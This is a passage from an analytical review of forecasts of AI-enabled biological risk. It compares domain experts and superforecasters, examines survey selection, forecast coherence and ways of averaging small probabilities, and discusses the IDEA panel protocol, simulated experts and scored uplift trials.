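People who think a man-made plague is likely have more reason to make a career of preventing one. Survey organisers who recruit through groups concerned with human extinction will select the most worried of them. In a reply to a reader, Williams and her colleagues acknowledged that they found some of the 2022 experts through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and organisations working on existential risk. They expected these experts to be more concerned about catastrophe than, say, attendees of the Global Health Security Conference.

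The 2025 survey fits this explanation because it recruited more broadly and found a much smaller gap. But it also asked about a smaller epidemic, which alone could have narrowed the gap.

The 2022 experts were more worried than the superforecasters about some outcomes and less worried about others. They expected more countries to be thought to have biological weapons programmes by 2050 (10.5, compared with the superforecasters' 7), but fewer international public health emergencies, fewer deadly laboratory escapes and fewer attacks with more than 100,000 deaths. Asked what share of a future expert panel would conclude that the United States had a weapons programme, the experts said 8.5% and the superforecasters said 30%. A general tendency to worry would have raised all of the experts' answers. Instead, they seem to have shared a belief that the worst case could be very bad, as one would expect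 of people recruited through organisations that study extinction.

Selection explains the trial forecasts less well, because the virologists gave higher answers than the biosecurity experts, whose jobs are more closely tied to the threat. Asking a random sample of biologists and public health specialists the 2022 extinction question would test the explanation directly. If they also answered around 1%, selection could not be the main reason for the gap.

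### Superforecasters and the past

Superforecasters often start from how frequently something has happened before. Large biological attacks have never happened, so this habit could explain their low forecasts of catastrophe.

The tournament's other answers don't fit this pattern neatly. The superforecasters' forecasts for natural epidemics were further below the historical rate than the experts' were. For attacks that kill more than 100,000 people, only the experts' median matched the historical rate of zero. The closest precedents for the laboratory trial were earlier uplift studies, reviewed by Peppin and colleagues, which found that AI gave no significant advantage over the internet. The superforecasters still predicted that AI would double the success rate in the trial.

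Superforecasters may expect technology to change things more slowly than specialists do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives examples from the 2022 questions that have since resolved. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the domain experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the domain experts 0.60 million. Both groups were too optimistic, but the superforecasters were less so.

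The same caution made superforecasters less accurate on AI. They gave a 9.3% probability to the score that language models reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, while domain experts gave it 21.4%. For MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the probabilities were 7.2% and 25%. Across all resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant.

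Expecting slow change therefore makes forecasts more accurate when a technology disappoints and less accurate otherwise. The technology disappointed in the trial, and the superforecasters did well there, as this explanation would lead us to expect. It would count against the explanation if superforecasters gave higher forecasts than specialists in a field where technology was moving fast, or if their written reasons showed no more doubt about technical progress than the specialists' did.

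Both groups would have forecast AI better by extending the recent trend, which is another way of using past behaviour. Individually, neither superforecasters nor domain experts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and neither did the median of all participants' forecasts.

### Forgetting how hard the work is

The best evidence that specialists underrate the difficulty of their own skills is the pattern of errors in the trial forecasts. The virologists' median forecast was about 23 percentage points too high for performance without AI and about 35 points too high for performance with it, so roughly two-thirds of their error was present even without AI. The superforecasters' median was less than 2 points too high without AI and about 11 points too high with it, so nearly all of their error concerned AI.

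The virologists therefore mainly misjudged novices. This makes sense for people who have done cell culture for years and mostly teach students who have a supervisor, a written protocol and colleagues to ask. The trial's designers, who had consulted experts, made a similar mistake.

However, there were only 17 virologists, and their forecasts for novices without AI were not significantly higher than everyone else's. Some experts Righetti interviewed took the opposite view and stressed how hard the work is even for trained biologists.

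To test whether familiarity with the work makes virologists overestimate novices, future surveys could ask them about novices in virology and in a field they themselves have never worked in, such as electronics. If they overestimated both groups equally, the cause would be optimism about beginners in general, not familiarity with the work. Virologists who regularly teach complete beginners should also make more accurate estimates than those who don't, because they see beginners fail every term. If their estimates were no better, the explanation would probably need revising.

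### Knowing the latest models

In the 2025 survey, both groups predicted that AI would match a team of virologists later than it did, and by the same margin, so unfamiliarity with recent models can't explain a difference between them.

Working in AI does not reliably make people better at predicting its progress. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted AI scores on two benchmarks and underestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters did so again in his follow-up for 2023, and that experts underestimated progress even more. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters underestimated progress more than experts did.

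Unfamiliarity with AI is a more plausible explanation for the 2024 interviews, since most of those virologists did not routinely use AI in their research. It does not explain the trial forecasts well, because someone who knew little about the newest models would probably have expected them to help less, which would have been closer to the result. Researchers could test this explanation by recording how often each respondent uses current models. If heavy users and non-users in the same profession gave the same forecasts, familiarity would not matter much.

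### Different readings of the same question

The 2022 experts' high forecasts of catastrophe did not match their low forecasts of large attacks. Williams suggested that they were thinking of a release by an AI, and the tournament's wording lends this some support. The tournament defined a non-state actor as a person, group or organisation without direct official ties to a government, and a respondent could reasonably think this excluded an AI.

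Karger and colleagues report that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither side had materially persuaded the other. At the end, the biorisk experts' median probability that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity was still more than twice the superforecasters'. This suggests that misreadings did not cause most of the disagreement, because discussion should have corrected them.

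The extinction question, however, was not part of these discussions, so participants had no chance to discover that they were reading it differently. The gap on that question also widened during the tournament. Half the experts left, but that does not explain the widening, since Williams found the same changes among the people who answered both surveys.

A survey could show how much of the gap comes from interpretation by asking each respondent to divide their total risk among named routes, with a category for anything else. If the experts put most of their 1% under "anything else", the two groups have largely been answering different questions. If they put it under attacks by states and terrorists, the disagreement is real, and the experts' forecast of zero large attacks by 2050 would need another explanation, such as a belief that nearly all the danger comes later.

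## Weaknesses of these studies and ways to reduce them

In early 2025, experts told the Forecasting Research Institute that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic was about 0.3%, and would be 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed a new sample later that year, the median estimate was still 0.3%. This mismatch is one reason to be careful with any single figure. Averaging the same answers in different ways can also change the result eightfold, and the main studies share authors and some respondents. Researchers have proposed better procedures but have tested them mostly in cybersecurity.

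### Whether the forecasts fit together

Let E be a human-caused epidemic in 2028, and C a model matching the top virologists by early 2026. P(E|C) means the probability of E assuming that C happens. One person's forecasts are coherent only if

P(E) = P(E|C) × P(C) + P(E|not C) × P(not C)

For someone who holds both of the experts' medians, this limits P(C) to 20%, and P(C) can be that high only if there is no risk when no model passes. If she puts the risk without a passing model at 0.1%, P(C) has to be about 14%, and at 0.2%, about 8%. Most of the 2025 respondents probably met this condition, since they expected such a model only after 2030.

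The rule applies to each person's answers. Group medians can break it even when every respondent is coherent, as in this invented example:

| Respondent | Baseline risk | Risk if a model passes | Chance that a model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.2% | 30% |
| B | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5% |
| C | 2% | 4% | 40% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 30% |

All three people obey the rule, even though the medians look impossible because 30% of 1.5% is 0.45%, which is more than the baseline. Medians can also look coherent when many respondents' answers are not. Researchers should therefore check each respondent's answers separately, ideally while the person is still answering. Righetti's software showed his reviewers the product of their estimates, and a similar tool could show people what their answers imply about the risk if no model passes.

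### Why the later sample still answered 0.3%

If the experts' conditional forecast was right, the baseline should have risen to about 1.5% once a model had matched the virologists. Chance is unlikely to explain why it didn't. No more than about a quarter of Parry and colleagues' 77 respondents gave an answer above 1%. If half of the people they might have recruited would have answered 1.5% or more, fewer than one in ten thousand samples of that size would contain so few high answers.

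The two surveys' results may differ because the second sample could have contained more sceptics within each profession. The mix of professions probably doesn't explain the difference, because superforecasters made up about a third of the first sample and two-fifths of the second, and their answers in the first survey resembled the experts'.

The wording also differed, because Parry and colleagues also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised their median. But their respondents were giving an ordinary baseline, and some may not have known that a model had already matched the virologists, whereas the earlier respondents had to think about a model doing so. People who give one number and then hear about an alarming new capability may also feel that the researchers expect a higher one. A future survey could test this by reminding a random half of its respondents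 of the latest test scores before asking for a baseline.

The test result may also have been a weaker sign of danger than the experts had assumed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the virologists' score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) at about 22%, so a model could match them and still get most of the questions wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that biological benchmarks often leave out real-world complexities, which makes even a very high score hard to interpret. By late 2025, people could also see that a model had passed the test without any obvious change in the world.

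As a precaution, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology that summer. Respondents who expected these decisions to bring stronger safeguards would have given lower forecasts of risk.

Respondents gave the second 0.3% forecast before they knew the laboratory trial's disappointing result, so the result can't explain that forecast. The result does support the view that the experts had read too much into a written test, which seems the most likely of the four explanations. If so, the 1.5% is a poor estimate of the current risk, even though its condition has been met.

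### How to average small probabilities

In the trial survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% (one in 20,000) or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. Few people have practice telling such small probabilities apart, and respondents have never had feedback to correct their estimates. When answers differ this much, the choice between averages such as the mean and median can affect the result more than who was surveyed.

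Suppose five people estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and they answer 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the five answers and takes the fifth root, is about 0.27%. The ordinary mean is about 2.3%. These averages correspond to 300, 270 and 2,300 expected deaths a year.

The averages also respond differently when one person changes their mind:

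| Change to the five answers | Median | Geometric mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.27% | 2.3% |
| Highest answer rises from 10% to 20% | 0.3% | 0.31% | 4.3% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.005% to 0.000005% | 0.3% | 0.07% | 2.3% |

Someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should put the risk at the mean, 2.3%, but one person who misreads the question can dominate the mean. The median avoids this, but it would stay at 0.3% even if the most worried person had excellent reasons and answered 50%. With the geometric mean, an answer ten times too high cancels one ten times too low, which suits multiplicative errors. But it gives great weight to differences between tiny numbers that people can barely distinguish, and a single answer of zero makes the average zero.

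The best average depends on the purpose. A median describes the typical respondent, which is mostly what the surveys set out to do. Someone estimating expected deaths needs something closer to the mean, after checking the highest answers for mistakes. The published quartiles of the trial survey imply a mean of at least about 0.33% but give no useful upper limit. Researchers could avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing their average in advance and publishing every answer anonymously.

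*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, uses a procedure that also helps keep estimates coherent. Its computer model runs many times, each time using all the estimates of one expert picked at random. This keeps a pessimist's estimates for different steps together, whereas taking a separate median for each step can combine numbers that no single expert believes. It also gives a worried minority a proportional share of the runs.

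### Small and overlapping samples

Only 3% of the experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute approached for its 2025 survey completed it, and the XPT's final biorisk medians came from seven people. Sending the same long survey to more people would reduce the statistical error, but the respondents would be no more typical, because people who agree to 5 to 15 hours of questions would still differ from those who refuse. It might help more to take a random sample of the experts who declined and pay them to answer only the baseline question. If their median were also near 0.3%, self-selection would be a much smaller worry.

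The studies also share researchers and forecasters. Williams and Righetti worked on several of them, and Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg worked on both the XPT and the 2025 survey. The five superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's model had also answered the 2025 survey, and Righetti thanks Williams and the institute in his report for help with a forecasting survey.

Some of the evidence that forecasters relied on also came from the same source. Peppin and colleagues list four early studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks, and one consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of them. Gryphon also helped OpenAI write its long-form questions about biological threats.

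How much this overlap matters depends on whether the studies tend to make the same mistakes. If *k* studies are equally precise, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent studies. Three studies with a correlation of 0.5 are worth one and a half. With a correlation of 0.8 they are worth barely more than one. Nobody knows the true correlation here, but it is unlikely to be zero when the same people choose the definitions and the recruitment channels.

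The overlap has a reasonable defence, since few people know both forecasting and biosecurity, and keeping the same team makes it easier to ask comparable questions. The institute has also published results that reflect badly on its forecasters, including that they predicted the VCT result too late and the trial result too high. The remedy is for a separate team to repeat the baseline question with respondents it recruits itself, and for every study to report how many of its respondents had taken part in an earlier one.

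### Whether such numbers should inform policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Their objection also applies to many forecasts of epidemics. Peppin, Kapoor and colleagues called research on AI and biological risk "often speculative" in their review.

Anterola and colleagues, who favour numerical risk models, explain why biological risk is especially difficult to model. In cybersecurity, researchers can compare their estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm from each success with records of real attacks. In biology, there have been effectively no sophisticated modern attempts, nobody has observed a complete attack of this kind succeed, and the death toll is hypothetical. Expert judgement can make the estimates more careful,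 but there are no recorded outcomes to check them against.

Murray and colleagues are slightly more hopeful and suggest that the absence of recent biological attacks at least sets an upper limit on the risk, but that limit is loose. If the risk were constant, eighty years without a deliberate attack that kills 100,000 people would rule out a yearly chance above about 3.7% with 95% confidence. This is about twelve times the 0.3% baseline, which also includes accidents.

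The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that even officials who reject every estimate must decide whether to pay for a safeguard, and their choice depends on some belief about the risk. Murray and colleagues argue that stating this belief as a number makes the risk easier to compare with others and the belief easier to correct. A prediction of a tenfold increase in harm is easier to prove wrong than a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase it. They cite American aviation rules, which limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours.

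The aviation comparison shows that regulators can use tiny probabilities, but not that biologists can estimate them. Aviation engineers can base their estimates on parts tests and accident records. A better argument for using numbers is that thresholds defined in words also leave uncertainty. Anthropic's lower threshold refers to models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make such weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company found it hard to be confident about whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed that threshold.

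Rough estimates can also be enough for some decisions. Righetti values 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. At that value, a safeguard costing $100 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths by 0.012 percentage points. To break even, it would have to remove 4% of the risk if the risk is 0.3%, and just over 1% of it if the risk is 1%. But if the risk is 0.005%, as the least worried quarter of the trial survey's respondents thought, even a perfect safeguard would cost more than it saved. To make this decision, an official only needs to know whether the risk is likely to be as low as the most sceptical respondents believe.

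Other decisions depend entirely on which forecasts an official accepts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* weighs the benefits of scientific progress against its dangers. For the more dangerous period it models, the yearly risk of human extinction from an engineered pathogen is 0.0002% on the superforecasters' figures and 0.0228% on the domain experts', more than a hundred times higher. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger here, because if a policy is worthwhile on one figure and harmful on the other, officials can't use the forecasts to decide whether to adopt it.

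One compromise is to report broad bands instead of exact percentages. Murray and colleagues describe an approach in which forecasters choose between order-of-magnitude bands, such as 0.01–0.1% and 0.1–1%. This avoids false precision, but officials still have to decide what to do when experts choose bands that are far apart.

### The IDEA protocol

Better interviewing can reduce some of these problems. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi method whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. It has four steps:

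1. Each expert makes a first estimate alone.
2. All the experts discuss their estimates together.
3. Each expert can revise the estimate in light of the discussion.
4. The researchers combine the second set of estimates.

For every quantity, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Suppose an expert thinks that 5% to 30% of novices would complete a laboratory task and is 60% confident in that range. The researchers then know she sees a 40% chance of a result outside it. If they had asked for a 90% range instead, she might have given the same two numbers and seemed much surer than she was.

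The discussion can reveal that two people have understood a question differently. The SaferAI team also gives the experts past cases, statistics and short exercises in estimating probabilities, and superforecasters question their reasoning. But discussion removes some of the protection that anonymity gives the experts against a persuasive colleague. In biology, a frank discussion of how an attack might succeed could also be dangerous in itself, as the XPT's organisers feared.

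Murray and colleagues ask for estimates at about five levels of AI ability. In cybersecurity, an expert might estimate a criminal group's chance of success if a particular test task were the hardest an AI model could reliably solve, then do the same for a harder task. Connecting these estimates gives a curve that relates test performance to risk. This would have been useful in the 2025 survey, where a model reached the VCT threshold within months and respondents had given no forecasts for higher scores. However, the VCT would fit the method poorly, because Murray and colleagues prefer a few substantial tasks to a long list of multiple-choice questions.

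They also tested whether a reviewer would accept numbers simply because they were on the page, the anchoring problem in Righetti's review. They gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but he was only one person, and his field has plenty of real incidents. A biologist checking a falsified estimate would have to rely on her own judgement rather than a record of attacks.

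A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work under this protocol. The work requires people who understand both AI and the field at risk, and Murray and colleagues note that there may be fewer of them in biology than in cybersecurity. A panel that spends a month on its estimates may reason more carefully than one that spends a day, but longer work also makes self-selection worse, so the panel may be even less typical of the profession.

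The paper also acknowledges that its method captures uncertainty about average harm but probably underestimates total harm when a few extreme events cause most of it. This matters a great deal for epidemics. Righetti's average death toll falls sharply when epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are excluded, which shows how large the effect could be. The paper recommends modelling such extreme events separately.

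### Expert panels for biology

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed Delphi-style panels to estimate how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage of a biological attack. They found that a RAND red-team study compared people with and without AI but rated whole plans rather than separate stages, and that SaferAI's work estimates each step, but for cyberattacks. No biological study yet combines coverage of every stage, an explicit baseline and a method that several companies accept.

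The panels would include biosecurity experts to judge what a test score means in practice, biological weapons specialists to judge whether a scenario is realistic, and people who work in biodefence to judge how well existing barriers perform. Because the members would have no database of attacks to consult, Anterola and colleagues stress calibration training and careful recording of disagreements.

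Virologists overestimated the novices in the laboratory trial most, which suggests that forecasting panels should include people who have watched complete beginners work. Staff from the trial or instructors on introductory laboratory courses could help correct such errors. Superforecasters could question the group's reasoning, as they do in SaferAI's panels.

Under the proposal, companies might one day agree to apply stricter safeguards when AI raises the estimated chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two. The increase would have to come at the stages that depend on physical work and practical skill, because models already do very well on questions about planning. Anterola and colleagues do not offer this as a working rule, since the estimates it needs don't exist.

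A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, is working on the problem in connection with the EU's AI Act. SaferAI leads the consortium's risk modelling, and Righetti was among those who advised on and reviewed SaferAI's method. The consortium will therefore not be fully independent of the earlier studies, so it would be useful for a second group to repeat at least some of its estimates.

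### Simulated experts

Suitable experts are scarce, so Murray and colleagues also tried using a language model in place of experts. They used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to generate profiles of cybersecurity specialists, each with a different background and approach, and had the estimating model answer as five of them in turn. The estimating model first analysed a test task, then gave a range of probabilities, looked for signs of over- or underconfidence and checked the answer against real conditions. They averaged the five results.

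The estimates passed several basic checks. They rose as the test tasks became harder, and they changed in the expected direction when the attacker grew more skilled or the defences improved. On two tests of similar abilities, the estimates of AI's effect differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. The simulated experts' results agreed closely with those of one of two groups of human experts.

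None of these checks shows that the model's answers are accurate. A model can be consistent and wrong, and close agreement with one human group is weaker evidence when there were two groups it could have matched. The five sets of answers also come from a single model, so they probably share its mistakes, as studies by the same authors may, and telling the model to think like a cautious engineer doesn't give it an engineer's experience.

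Simulating experts would be even harder in biology. SaferAI has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, where a model's training data contain many descriptions of real incidents. For epidemics, a model may have been trained on the published forecasts, in which case an answer of 0.3% would repeat them rather than add a new estimate. Simulated experts seem more useful for preparing a survey than for replacing one. Researchers could run them hundreds of times to find ambiguous questions, or to see which estimates affect the total most, and then have the human experts focus on those.

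### Forecasts that trials can score

Comparing forecasts with results is the best protection against unreliable judgement. SaferAI plans to publish predictions for trials of AI's effect on cyberattacks before the trials begin. Parry and colleagues have already done this for the laboratory trial, which makes it possible to give more weight to accurate forecasters. The 15 people who predicted the trial best, about the top fifth, lowered their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak from 0.18% to 0.10% after learning the results. But the researchers concede that the top-fifth cutoff was arbitrary, and a single trial is a narrow test of skill.

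Forecasters need varied trials with rules that the organisers set in advance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study that could serve as a model. Non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had AI from the start, another never had it, and a third worked without it on the first day and with it on the second. This design separates AI's help in making a plan from its help in improving one. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

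The study confirmed a material increase in ability only for radiological attacks, so someone who always predicted that AI would help, or always predicted that it wouldn't, would have been wrong at least once. This makes the study a better test of forecasters than a trial where the same low guess scores well on every question. Its weakness is that the scores are expert opinions about whether a plan would work, whereas the laboratory trial checked whether people had grown cells or made a virus.

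Small trials can also make it hard to score forecasts fairly. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic had set a twofold improvement as a warning sign in its own trials, and measured improvements of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5. Both trials were small, and the figures came without confidence intervals. A forecaster who had predicted that Opus 4.5 would pass the twofold mark would have been wrong by an amount that could easily be due to chance. It is fairer to ask forecasters how large the improvement will be than whether it will pass a threshold.

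Repeating the laboratory trial could also test the conditional forecasts directly. Parry and colleagues' respondents have already estimated what they would think the outbreak risk was after various results. Their median estimate was 0.7% if a quarter of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. If a repeat produced that result and the same people then answered about 0.7%, their conditional forecasts would have closely matched their later beliefs. If they still answered 0.2%, that would be good reason to think the 1.5% in the earlier survey did not describe what experts would believe once a model passed.
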